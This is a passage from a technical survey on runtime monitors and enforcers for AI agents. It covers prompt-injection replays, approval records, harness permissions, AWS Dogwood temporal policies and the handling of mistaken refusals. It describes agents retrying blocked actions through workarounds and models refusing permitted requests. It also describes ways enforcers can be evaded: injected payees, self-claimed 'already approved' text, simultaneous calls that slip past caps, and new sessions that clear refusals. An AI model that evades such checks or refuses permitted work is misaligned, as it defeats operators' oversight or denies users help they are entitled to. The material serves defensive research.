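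The survey by Dantas and colleagues reports reductions in unsafe actions ranging from 65.37% for household agents to 100% in AgentSpec's household tests. These figures come from separate studies with different tasks, so a company can't treat them as the expected range for its own agent. The effects on task completion vary even more.

The 65.37% figure comes from ProbGuard, whose agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. ProbGuard predicts violations by learning from past runs how likely an agent is to move from one state to another, then estimating the chance that the current run will reach an unsafe state. TRAC instead samples possible continuations. In driving tests, ProbGuard gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms. Such warnings give a human time to step in, but the export rule hardly needs them because the enforcer can wait for the export call and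 block it with certainty.

An enforcer tested on τ-bench blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they tended to make further unsafe attempts instead of finding a permitted way to do the task. Dantas and colleagues call the loss in task completion the "verifier tax". They suggest, though nobody has tested this, that a model has rarely encountered a blocked action in training, so it makes more mistakes afterwards, and each mistake leads it into less familiar situations. If the model makes an error with probability ε at each of T steps, the expected number of errors could then grow as T²ε instead of Tε.

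The verifier tax isn't inevitable, since Agent-C's agents did more useful work on tasks from the same benchmark. The models and rules were different, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the enforcers. Still, having the agent look for a permitted call after a rejection, as Agent-C does, or telling it which step is missing, as ContrAgent does, seems better than only refusing to run the call. But some agents don't use this help. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after receiving an explanation, although it could have.

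### Tests on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues examined whether a company needs temporal logic for this or whether a list of risky actions would do. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC through the monitor MonPoly, using five general rules that require an earlier approval for deletions, payments, sending data out, switching off protections and controlling devices.

Because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, the formal monitor did no better with these rules than a keyword list would have. It did especially badly in banking, where legitimate tasks often involve payments, flagging 97.4% of successful attacks on GPT-4o but also 79.2% of harmless runs. On STAC, MonPoly flagged the harmful last step in 347 of 483 attacks. VeriMon and DejaVu flagged the same 347, so changing the monitor would not have helped.

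The formal rules did better when they could refer to particular people. In one pair of AgentDojo runs, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The harmless run pays a supplier who appears in the transaction records. The attacked run pays an account that appears only in the text of an email. The calls have the same names in the same order, and what distinguishes the runs is where the account number came from. The researchers' rule was

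always ∀p (transfer(p) → once known_payee(p))

where *known_payee(p)* means that p appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. They wrote a similar rule for the recipients of emails.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any data sent out | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

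This comparison included only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless email runs. But across the pooled runs from all the models in AgentDojo, the more specific rules removed 75 false alarms in banking and 37 in email, and added none. A hand-written program with a memory could apply the same rules, so the argument for temporal logic is again that other people can read and reuse the rules.

A rule that flags 24% of harmless runs still flags far too many for an enforcer to use. Xiao and colleagues got much lower rates on AgentDojo with ContrAgent, whose rule uses more information. It blocks a call that changes something if the call's target came from a tool's output, the user never mentioned it, and it isn't a legitimate target for the task. Across 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of harmless runs. But the legitimate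 targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a company wouldn't have for a new request. Of the attacks ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call. Some of these only changed what the agent wrote in its reply.

The choice of rules also mattered on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. ContrAgent, with rules derived from the benchmark's list of risks, flagged 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. Both teams used temporal logic and deterministic checks, so the difference must come mostly from what the rules and propositions covered.

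These replays show when an enforcer could have acted, but not what an agent would have done after a block. In 52.4% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, at least one of Kekatos and colleagues' general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, the first alarm came at that call, which is still in time for an enforcer that checks calls before they run. The remaining 29.9% triggered no alarm.

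The three collections of recordings also lack much of the information needed to check temporal rules, including clock times, the state of the system before and after an action, and whether an action can be undone. To test a rule that consent to an export expires after 24 hours, the researchers had to write their own logs. MonPoly correctly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours, but such a test can't show how often expired consent is a problem in practice.

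Approvals are missing from AgentDojo runs because each run has a single user message, which sets the task, so the user has no chance to approve or reject anything the agent proposes. STAC has several user messages per run, but in most of its attacks the agent reaches the harmful step without asking the user for approval. For comparison, the researchers counted approvals in recorded runs from τ-bench, whose policies require the agent to get confirmation before it changes anything.

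| Collection | Average user messages per run | Runs with an approval before the relevant action |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1.00 | 0% |
| STAC | 2.61 | 0.6% |
| τ-bench | 7.08 | 52.5% |

The relevant action is the harmful step in STAC and the change to the database in τ-bench. The τ-bench runs would therefore suit tests of rules about approvals, but they have no attack labels. Kekatos and colleagues recommend combining τ-bench's longer conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels in one collection. They also list twelve fields to record for each event, including the time, session, recipient, source of the information and an approval identifier. With that identifier, a monitor could check whether a manager had approved the particular export the agent was about to make.

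## Authorization as a recorded event

An approval identifier is useful only if neither the user nor the model can invent one. A user's claim that a manager has approved the export, as in turn 3 of the violating conversation, does not prove that the manager did. If the labeller accepted the claim as an authorization, any user could lift a refusal by claiming approval, even though the formula and the monitor would still be correct.

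The record of an approval therefore needs an authenticated source, storage that the model can't write to, and a link to the specific request. Without authentication, a user can pose as the manager. If the model can write to the record, an attacker who manipulates the model can make it enter a false approval. Without a link to the request, a genuine approval for customer 5230's records could be used to release customer 4417's.

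### Approvals and refusals in agent harnesses

Coding agents have a similar problem whenever they need permission to run a command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes how the harness can handle it. A harness is the program that sends requests to a language model, runs the tools the model calls, and decides what the model may do without asking. Joshi built a desktop harness called Crewroom, tested ten others by hand, and recorded 30 design decisions, each with conditions that should always hold and cases that break them. The catalogue reflects one developer's experience, and "tested" means that a condition passed a test in Crewroom.

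When a person answers a permission request with "always allow", the harness saves a standing grant, which covers later commands without asking again. The grant may cover only the exact command, every command with the same beginning, or every use of a tool. Joshi requires the harness to show the person what the grant covers before saving it, and to save it only where the model can't write in any mode. This is easy to get wrong, because a command running in a sandbox (a restricted environment) may still be able to change the settings file in the user's home folder, and a scheduled task may run a settings command that adds a grant while nobody is watching. Joshi's test is to try writing to the grant file in every mode, both with every file tool and from a sandboxed shell, and all attempts must fail.

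The harness gives each permission request its own identifier so that it can link each answer to a request, and it rejects answers to requests that are unknown or already answered. A harness that keeps only one "current request" can apply a person's click to a request that person never saw. In Joshi's design, text from web pages and other agents never counts as consent. The catalogue also warns about a model that writes "already approved" in the description of its own call. Approval is easier to verify in a coding harness, because the person at the keyboard is usually entitled to approve. A support agent's user is not, so the company has to authenticate the manager separately.

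Joshi also lists a failure in which an old "always allow" overrides a newer prohibition. Writing "once authorize" in the export rule makes the same mistake. Joshi recommends deciding refusals first, but found that Crewroom itself did not always do so.

The harness also has to report a refusal to the model. According to Joshi, a bare "denied" leads to retries and workarounds. The message should identify what caused the refusal (a person, a rule, the current mode, a safety check or the absence of anyone to ask) and state that the action did not happen. For strict rules, it should also forbid workarounds. Joshi notes that the wording can discourage models from retrying a refused action in a different form but can't prevent it, and leaves open whether they still do this.

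The source of a refusal also matters for monitoring. In one of Joshi's cases, a harness shuts down while a permission request is open, the closing process returns "cancel", and the harness treats this as the person's refusal. A monitor that set *refuse* from such a record would enforce a refusal the person never made.

### How Dogwood describes an agent's history

In August 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Dogwood, an open-source language for rules about what an agent has already done. AWS applies these rules in AgentCore Gateway, a service through which a company can route its agents' tool calls. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that agents have no access to the rules' logic or the stored history.

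Dogwood extends Cedar, an AWS language in which each rule permits or forbids an action. The gateway allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. Cedar evaluates only the current request, so it has the same limitation as a single-message filter. Dogwood adds conditions on earlier events. Its operators abbreviate formulas in a core subset of metric first-order temporal logic, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*. For each request, the software evaluates the temporal condition on the history and passes the result as an extra field to Cedar, which makes the decision.

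The two main operators correspond to ones we have already used:

| Dogwood | Notation used here |
|---|---|
| formerly within 1h A | once[≤1 h] A |
| A since within 1h B | A since[≤1 h] B |

The first-order part lets a condition compare details of an earlier event with the current request. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if an approval tool returned "approved" within the last hour for the same stock and number of shares. An approval to sell 100 shares therefore doesn't cover a sale of 200. But the rule doesn't limit an approval to one sale, so it would also cover a second sale of 100 shares in that hour.

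The events themselves come from tool calls. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines three kinds:

| Event | When the gateway records it |
|---|---|
| request | It has authorized a call |
| response | The tool has returned successfully |
| error | It has denied a call, or the tool has failed |

### An approval that works once

One of AWS's example policies lets an agent make one transfer per approval. A completed balance lookup stands in for the approval. With the names shortened, the policy is

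```
permit transfer_funds when temporal {
    !transfer_funds::response
    since within 1h get_account_balance::response
}
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The condition holds if a lookup has finished within the last hour and no transfer has finished since then. A separate rule permits all lookups. Suppose the agent makes these requests one after another, within an hour:

| Request | State of the history | Decision |
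|---|---|---|
| Transfer | No approval | Deny |
| Lookup | Not relevant | Allow |
| Transfer | Approval, no completed transfer since | Allow |
| Transfer | A transfer has completed since the approval | Deny |
| Lookup | Not relevant | Allow |
| Transfer | New approval, no completed transfer since | Allow |

The policy has to refer to transfer responses because the history already includes the current request when the gateway evaluates the condition. If the policy referred to requests instead, every transfer would block itself. Referring to responses also means that a failed transfer leaves the approval unused, since it produces an error and not a response.

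### Three transfers at the same moment

Waiting for responses causes a problem when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ describes AWS's example of a $5,000 cap on transfers, where an agent requests three $2,000 transfers before any of them has finished. The table shows the total the rule uses at each request.

| Transfer | Total of responses | Total of requests, including this one |
|---|---|---|
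| First | $0 | $2,000 |
| Second | $0 | $4,000 |
| Third | $0 | $6,000 |

A rule that adds up responses allows all three transfers, and $6,000 leaves the account. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requests, makes it deny the third. If each transfer finished before the next began, the responses would total $4,000 at the third transfer, and the first rule would still allow it but deny a fourth. When the calls are simultaneous, that rule doesn't limit how many get through. Counting requests is stricter in another way, because a transfer that the gateway authorized but the bank rejected still counts towards the cap.

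The one-use approval policy seems to have the same weakness. If the agent sends two transfers together after a single approval, the gateway would allow both, because each follows a recent approval and neither has completed yet. The developer can't fix this by checking for transfer requests instead of completed transfers, since each transfer's own request would then block it. AWS advises waiting for a response before sending any call that depends on it. This would prevent the problem, but only if the software that issues the calls waits. The payment tool could also require an approval number and reject any number it has already accepted.

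### The export rule in Dogwood

AWS's documentation contains no policy equivalent to the export rule, so this account of how the rule would work in Dogwood is an inference from the documented operators and events. The past version of the formula would need almost no change to become a policy that forbids the export while "¬authorize since refuse" is true. The developer would then have to decide which recorded events count as *refuse* and *authorize*.

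A refusal in prose is not one of these events, so the gateway has no refusal on record when the agent calls *export_records* in turn 4 of the violating conversation. A company can also route calls to the language model itself through the gateway, but a refusal would presumably still count as a successful response.

A developer might try using "error" events as refusals. One of AWS's examples does something similar by forbidding transfers for three minutes after a denied balance lookup. For exports, the policy could forbid *export_records* if a call for the same customer produced an error in the last 24 hours. However, "error" covers both denials and tool failures, and the documented fields don't include the cause. The policy would therefore treat a failed call as a refusal. Each denied retry would also add a new error and restart the 24 hours:

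| Time | What happens when the agent tries to export | Blocked until |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | The tool times out | Tuesday 9:00 |
| Monday 15:00 | The gateway denies the call | Tuesday 15:00 |
| Tuesday 14:00 | The gateway denies the call | Wednesday 14:00 |

Nobody has refused this export, but an agent that keeps trying could stay blocked indefinitely. An exception for approvals would let a manager end the block, though the manager would be overriding a timeout.

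A better solution is to record refusals with a tool call, as suggested earlier, and to add a tool for approvals. The agent calls *record_refusal* with the customer number whenever it declines an export, and *check_approval* to find out whether a manager has approved one. In shortened form, the policy is

```
forbid export_records when temporal {
    !check_approval::response{same customer, approved}
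    since within 24h record_refusal::response{same customer}
}
```

A second rule permits exports in general. In the violating conversation, the gateway records the refusal in turn 1 and denies the export in turn 4, regardless of what the user claimed in turn 3. In the compliant conversation, *check_approval* returns "approved" in turn 4, and the gateway allows both exports.

The agent must be able to ask for the approval but not record it. *check_approval* should therefore read the company's approval system, where the manager has logged in and approved this export. Having the manager call an approval tool through the gateway wouldn't be enough. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that the gateway keeps a separate history for each authenticated caller, even if two callers use the same session identifier. The approval would go into the manager's history, so the agent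 would still be refused.

If the agent refuses in prose without calling *record_refusal*, the gateway has no recorded refusal to enforce, so the company might have a labeller read the replies and call *record_refusal* in the agent's place.

### Where the history begins and ends

Dogwood's conditions apply to a single session. The caller, normally the company's application, chooses the session identifier and sends it with its first request to the gateway. A new identifier starts an empty history, so AWS warns that a limit on calls per session does not protect against a determined caller, who can start another session. A refusal recorded in one session likewise does not carry over to a new one.

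AWS recommends one session per conversation for most agents. Under the export rule, a user could then escape a refusal by opening a new chat. If the application uses one identifier per user instead, the refusal carries over to that user's next conversation, but it wouldn't apply to a colleague with a separate login.

Authentication matters for the session as well as for the approval. Without it, everyone who sends a gateway the same session identifier shares one history, and AWS describes temporal policies on such a gateway as advisory. Under the export policy above, one user's successful approval check could then lift a refusal recorded for another. With authentication, the gateway puts the session identifier and the original caller's identity in a signed token, which accompanies the request through AWS's other agent services. Neither the agent nor those services can change the token. Any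 company software along the way must forward it. The link doesn't work across AWS accounts or regions.

A session expires after 24 hours without activity, and no condition can look back more than 24 hours. A refusal under the export policy therefore expires after 24 hours, even if the operator wanted it to last until a manager lifts it. A refusal at 9:00 on Monday has no effect at 10:00 on Tuesday unless the agent has repeated it.

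A session also ends when the company adds or updates a temporal policy. The next request in that session fails with a conflict error, and the application must start a new session with an empty history. AWS does this because the recorded events no longer match the current rules. Correcting an unrelated temporal policy on the engine that holds the export rule would therefore erase every standing refusal.

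The company can avoid most of these problems by storing refusals in its own database. The policy would permit an export only if a lookup in the last minute had returned "no standing refusal" for that customer. The gateway would deny an export without a successful lookup, whereas the earlier policy would allow it. If the gateway lost its history, the agent would only have to repeat the lookup. But the database would then keep track of refusals, which the temporal formula was supposed to do, and Dogwood would only check that the agent had looked them up.

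### Other limits, and changes since August

AWS allows at most 25 temporal policies per policy engine and three temporal operators per policy. The export policy needs one operator. As written earlier, the variant in which a refused request needs a new approval for every export uses four, so a developer would have to shorten it or split it into two "forbid" policies.

A company that runs Dogwood itself must also build a reliable event log. InfoQ's list of requirements includes trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers. AWS intended the interpreter it released in August only for trying out the language. It has since released a Dogwood Local Engine, but any engine will produce wrong results if the log is wrong.

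Cedar's automated analysis is the most important thing developers give up by using Dogwood. Cedar is simple enough for software to prove facts about a set of rules, such as whether any request could get past them. Dogwood's temporal conditions don't support this analysis, so AWS made it a separate language. AWS argues that controlling agents with policies works at scale only if people can reason about the policies more easily than about the agents. A team can partly compensate by first running a temporal policy in a mode that only logs its decisions, but this tests only the sequences of calls that occur during the trial.

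AWS now offers a preview of Greenlight, a service that may restore some of this analysis. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a language model drafts policies from a company's documents and records. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicts between rules and for ways an agent could reach resources it shouldn't. The company can deploy the approved policies to AgentCore Gateway. The analyst Frank Dickson says in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) that Greenlight examines every order in which an agent could call its tools, and that its rules can depend on earlier events. It is unclear whether the analysis covers temporal conditions written in Dogwood.

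Dickson also points out that Greenlight's proofs assume the tools report correctly what they did. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't cover that error. Greenlight also has no information about who is a manager unless a rule or tool call supplies it. Even with a proof that no export can follow a refusal without an approval, the company would still have to make sure that *check_approval* returns "approved" only when an authorized manager has agreed to that export.

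## Whether a standing refusal prevents recovery from error

Letting only managers lift a refusal protects correct refusals, but an agent can also refuse by mistake. Suppose customer 4417 logs in and asks the support agent for a copy of her own records. The agent mistakes her for someone else and refuses. Her next message shows who she is, but under the export rule the enforcer still blocks the export until a manager lifts the refusal.

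### Two kinds of permanence

A violation of a safety property is permanent, but it concerns the past, so the conversation can continue. After an unapproved export, the agent can tell the affected customer, delete the file and handle the next request correctly, because the export rule doesn't restrict any of those actions.

A standing refusal limits what can happen later in a conversation, even when nobody breaks a rule. If no manager responds, customer 4417 never gets her records. The monitor reports "undecided" after every turn, as it does for any compliant conversation, so an operator who checks only for violations will miss the problem.

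A badly designed enforcer can restrict the agent's later actions because of a past violation. For example, if it halts the agent after any violation, the agent can't tell the affected customer what happened.

A standing refusal can be mistaken because the agent misjudged the request, or because the labeller recorded something else, such as a temporarily unavailable tool, as a refusal.

### The conflict in formulas

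To state the conflict exactly, let *mistaken* be true in any turn where the agent refuses a request it should have carried out. Nobody can label this proposition reliably at the time, or the agent could use the label to avoid the mistake, but a reviewer can often decide it later. An operator might want both of these rules:

permanence: always(refuse → always ¬perform)

correction: always((refuse ∧ mistaken) → eventually perform)

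If the agent refuses by mistake in turn 1, the permanence rule forbids an export in that turn and every later turn, while the correction rule requires an export in at least one of them. No trace can satisfy both. The rules are compatible only if the agent never refuses by mistake.

The running rule avoids the contradiction by replacing "always ¬perform" with "¬perform weak-until authorize". The following trace satisfies both the running rule and the correction rule:

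{refuse, mistaken}, {authorize}, {perform}

However, the running rule allows the export only once someone has authorized it. Any trace that satisfies both rules must therefore also satisfy

always((refuse ∧ mistaken) → eventually authorize)

Someone has to respond to every mistaken refusal, and a monitor can't ensure that anyone does. Without a time limit, this formula is also a liveness property, so the monitor can't report that the managers have failed to respond.

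A company can also correct the mistake outside the agent. *Perform* refers to the agent's own export, so an employee who sends customer 4417 her records by hand doesn't break even the permanence rule. The correction rule would require "eventually served", where *served* is true whoever provides the records. The company can then make the agent's refusal absolute and still get the customer her records, but only if a person responds.

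### How mistaken refusals accumulate

Suppose the labeller wrongly sets *refuse* in 1% of turns, errors are independent, and refusals never expire. The chance that a 50-turn conversation contains no such error is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. In the other 39.5% of conversations, the enforcer starts blocking the export at some point and continues to the end unless someone lifts the refusal.

If each refusal expires after five turns, just as many conversations contain a wrongful block, but the export is unavailable in a given turn only if the labeller made an error in that turn or one of the previous four. The chance of this is 1 − 0.99⁵, so about 4.9% of conversations are blocked in any given turn. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

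| False *refuse* labels per turn | Conversations blocked at some point in 50 turns | Conversations blocked at any moment, with five-turn expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 92.3% | 22.6% |

How much a manager's approval helps depends on how quickly it comes. Let *p* be the chance of a false *refuse* in any turn, and *r* the chance that a manager lifts a standing refusal in any turn. From the update rule for the monitor's bit, the share *b* of blocked conversations eventually settles at the value where

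b = p + (1 − p)(1 − r)b

which gives b = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)). With p = 1%, about 4.8% of conversations are blocked if managers lift a refusal with a 20% chance per turn. The share rises to 16.8% if that chance is 5%, and to 50.3% if it is 1%.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A labeller that misreads a phrase once will misread it every time, so errors would probably affect fewer conversations but recur within them. Expiry would then help less, because each new error restarts the five turns. A block also does no harm if the user doesn't want the export. The 39.5% figure therefore illustrates how quickly a small error rate adds up when nothing clears the errors, but it isn't a forecast for any particular company.

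### How often models refuse by mistake

Recent studies measure mistaken refusals that models make on their own, without a temporal rule. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models recover when a harmless user explains a request that looked harmful. For example, one user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later explains that it is for a marketing course. The researchers simulated 5,970 conversations from 398 such requests. For each request, they listed the pieces of information that would meet the user's harmless need, 18 on average, and measured how many the model provided.

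The first reply provided between 10.5% and 37.6% of this information, depending on the model. When the user stated the harmless purpose at the start, the figure was between 25% and 72%, so the models had withheld information they could have given. When users explained their purpose over several turns, 13 of the 14 models eventually provided more than when they had the explanation from the start.

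The kind of follow-up mattered. The table shows how far the information in a reply was above or below the same model's average.

| User's message | Difference in information provided |
|---|---|
| Explains the purpose | +16.4 points |
| Asks again and includes the purpose | +14.9 points |
| Asks a related question | +8.6 points |
| Objects or rephrases, without new information | −7.1 points |
| "Let me think" | −14.9 points |
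| "I see, okay" | −16.1 points |

Zheng and colleagues interpret the last two rows as a sign that models become more cautious when users disengage. A simpler explanation is that a reply to "I see, okay" rarely needs to contain new information.

The models also gave more harmful replies as the conversations continued. With clarification, the share of conversations containing at least one harmful reply rose from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 4.3% to 22.4% for GPT-5.4, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Clarification doesn't explain the whole increase, because a longer conversation has more replies that could be harmful. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the average score of the worst reply rose from 1.5 to 3.3 on a five-point scale even without clarification, and to 3.9 with it.

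*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models on requests that are safe in a given setting but often look unsafe outside it. It used 30 settings, such as a student debating controversial questions for an ethics course, with 20 requests in each. Qwen2-VL refused around 70% of the requests on average, while DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with more than 60%. However, the researchers described the setting only in the first turn and afterwards gave the model at most its last four responses. Some refusals may therefore have occurred because the model no longer had the information that made the request safe. Software that shortens long conversations could cause the same problem.

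A refusal can also affect a model's later answers even when no rule requires the model to keep refusing. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models for negative opinions about institutions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about long-known problems. In some conversations, the model first received an extreme request on an unrelated subject and usually refused it. This exchange lowered the share of opinion questions the model then answered by 11.8 to 30.5 percentage points on five models, but raised it by 16.8 points on Claude Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5.

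Some of the reduction may have a cause other than refusal, since a harmless factual question beforehand also lowered the share, by 17.8 points on average. But when Jordan repeated the test with requests from public benchmarks that models sometimes answered and sometimes refused, an earlier unrelated refusal still made models less likely to help, while a harmless question did not. A mistaken refusal may therefore lead to others in the same conversation, including on subjects the enforcer's rule doesn't cover.

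### Lifting a mistaken refusal

An operator can add ways for a mistaken refusal to end, but each could also end a correct one.

| Remedy | What allows the action | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | The new request differs from the refused one | The user rewords a correctly refused request |
| Expiry | Enough time passes | The user waits |
| New evidence | Someone establishes a relevant fact | The user makes up the evidence |
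| Human review | A reviewer approves the request | Nobody responds, or the reviewer approves without checking |
| Corrected label | An auditor removes a false *refuse* from the trace | The auditor removes a real refusal |

*Narrower scope* works well when the agent has objected to only part of a request. Jordan took 265 requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, that models had sometimes refused. Another model rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic, and 263 of the rewritten requests got an answer on all four attempts. An agent that refuses to write instructions can therefore still explain the topic. Under the export rule, an agent that refuses to send the whole file can still tell the customer how to obtain it.

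*Expiry* only lets the agent decide again, and the agent may make the same decision. In Jordan's data, only 1.9% to 15.0% of each model's refused requests got a mixture of refusals and answers on four fresh attempts. For most of the others, a second attempt would probably not have changed the result. Expiry is more useful against random labelling errors than against a consistent misjudgement by the agent.

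*New evidence* can correct a misjudgement, as the results of Zheng and colleagues show. But all the users in their test were honest, and a dishonest user could write the same sentence about a marketing course. The evidence should therefore come from a source the user doesn't control. For customer 4417, this could be the login system. Let *verified* be true when that system confirms that the user is the customer whose records the agent would export. The rule becomes

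always(perform → ¬((¬authorize ∧ ¬verified) since refuse))

After a refusal, either an approval or a successful identity check now allows the export. The rule still forbids the export in the violating conversation, because that user can't log in as the other customer. This rule suits refusals based on doubts about identity, but not refusals for other reasons, such as a court order that forbids any release of the records. The operator should therefore specify which evidence can lift each kind of refusal.

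*Human review* can cover cases that no rule anticipated, but it needs a process of its own. The company can give reviewers a list of standing refusals, with the time and reason of each. It can also set a deadline:

always((refuse ∧ appeal) → eventually[≤24 h] decision)

Here *appeal* means that the user contests the refusal in the same turn, and *decision* means that a reviewer approves or rejects the request. Appeals made in a later turn would need a slightly different formula. Under the rule, the reviewer can uphold a correct refusal. If nobody decides within 24 hours, the monitor can alert a supervisor while the export remains blocked.

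*Correcting a label* is appropriate when the agent never refused. The auditor changes turn 1 from {refuse} to { } and reruns the monitor from the start of the stored trace, which clears the bit. A manager doesn't need to approve the export, because there was no refusal to lift. To prevent abuse, the company should keep the original label and a record of who changed it.

### After a rule has been broken

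Restarting the monitor might be a general way to recover from errors. The variant of TRAC with a reset does this by restoring the original formula as soon as the remaining formula becomes true or false. Alamdari and colleagues credit this strategy to a 2011 paper by Maggi and colleagues on monitoring business rules.

TRAC's reset doesn't help with a mistaken standing refusal. TRAC resets only after a final verdict, and the export rule produces one only when the agent breaks it. If an enforcer blocks every forbidden export, no violation occurs, so TRAC never resets. Without an enforcer, the agent would have to break the rule once before TRAC cleared the refusal, and the reset would clear a correct refusal in the same way. Resetting on a timer would be like letting refusals expire, except that it could clear a refusal made only a moment earlier.

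A company can also write rules about what must happen after a breach. Philosophers call such a rule a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when someone has already failed to do what they should. With *standing* again meaning that a refusal is in force, the company could require the agent to tell the affected customer about an unapproved export within a day:

always((perform ∧ standing) → eventually[≤24 h] notify)

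The monitor must check this rule separately from the export rule. If a developer joins the two with "and", the whole formula becomes permanently false at the unapproved export, so its verdict can't show whether the agent later notified the customer. Separate verdicts let an operator distinguish a breach that was followed by a notification from one that wasn't. An enforcer must also allow the notification. If it blocks all messages to customers after a breach, the agent can't comply with the notification rule.

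The drawback is that a company might come to accept the breach as long as the notification follows. The notification doesn't retrieve the records, so it should be an additional requirement and not an alternative way to comply.

Robust LTL, a variant of the logic proposed by Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider, describes how badly a system breaks a rule. Where ordinary LTL gives "always A" one of two values, robust LTL distinguishes five cases on an infinite trace:

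- A holds in every turn.
- A fails in only finitely many turns.
- A holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often.
- A holds in at least one turn, but only finitely many.
- A never holds.

Suppose A means that the agent makes no export during a standing refusal. Robust LTL gives a better value to an agent that makes one unapproved export and then complies forever than to one that keeps making them. But it gives the same value to an agent that breaks the rule once as to one that breaks it a hundred times, if both then comply forever. We also can't tell from an unfinished conversation whether the breaches have stopped for good. For a support agent, counting unapproved exports would be more useful. Robust LTL also wouldn't help customer 4417, whose agent never broke the rule.

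### Giving the agent something else to do

Refusing to act can be unsafe. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching an obstacle at high speed, where refusing to steer can cause a crash. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, therefore has a monitor that predicts whether an action will lead to danger and a fallback policy that chooses a safer action.

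Pandya and colleagues train both parts together, using a number ℓ(s) that measures how far a state s is from failure. In the driving task, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. In a shopping task, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation z is the closest the system will come to failure if it does everything it can to stay safe:

V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(sₜ))

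If V(z) is negative, no policy can avoid failure. ReGuard estimates this value for each action the agent proposes. It allows the action if the estimate is positive and otherwise substitutes the fallback policy's action. The guardrail is a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model trained in simulators by reinforcement learning.

When ReGuard drove the simulated car itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2% for a controller with exact information about the car's surroundings. When judging proposed actions, GPT-5 wrongly rejected 94% of those from which a good driver could still have recovered, while ReGuard rejected 1%. But ReGuard overestimated how often its own fallback policy could recover, and identified only 56% of the actions from which that policy could not.

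Another experiment had ReGuard supervise other driving models and compared it with a guard that could only stop the run. The stopping guard had the fewest failures because it ended the simulation before the crash, but the cars reached their goal no more often than without a guard. Combining the stopping guard's warnings with a separate recovery policy didn't help much either, because the guard had learned to recognize only actions that cause a crash immediately and so warned too late.

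In the shopping task, ReGuard kept the cart within budget in seven of eight cases, the same as GPT-4o and two more than the untrained version of its model. Eight cases are too few to draw much from. The method also needs a simulator that shows the consequences of each action, and it must be retrained if the safety requirement changes.

Recovering from danger, as ReGuard does, is different from recovering from a mistaken refusal. If failure in the export example means that records reach the wrong person, declining to export is always the safest action, so a guardrail trained this way would never reconsider a refusal. To make it do so, the developers would have to count the harm of not acting as a failure too, which would make sense if, say, a patient needed her medical records before an operation.

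MENTOR, by Anand and colleagues, is closer to the support agent's situation because it gives a blocked agent instructions for what to do next. Its formulas include prohibitions and also things the agent must do before it finishes, such as making the booking the user asked for. The researchers call an unfulfilled requirement an open duty.

MENTOR turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment determines their results. At each position, it marks the calls that would make a violation unavoidable and those that would help fulfil an open duty. If the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago without first checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the rule, and gives the exact call that would check the distance. If the order is right but an argument is wrong, a solver suggests a permitted value. MENTOR also keeps the agent from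 ending the task while a duty is open, up to a limit on the number of calls.

MENTOR can deliver this advice as text or influence the next call directly. In the direct version, it assigns zero probability to tokens that lead only to forbidden calls and raises the probability of useful calls. It raises that probability further each time the agent passes over a useful call.

The researchers ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs complied with the manual and completed the task. The table gives the percentage of successful tasks in four areas, without MENTOR and with its written advice.

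| Area | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

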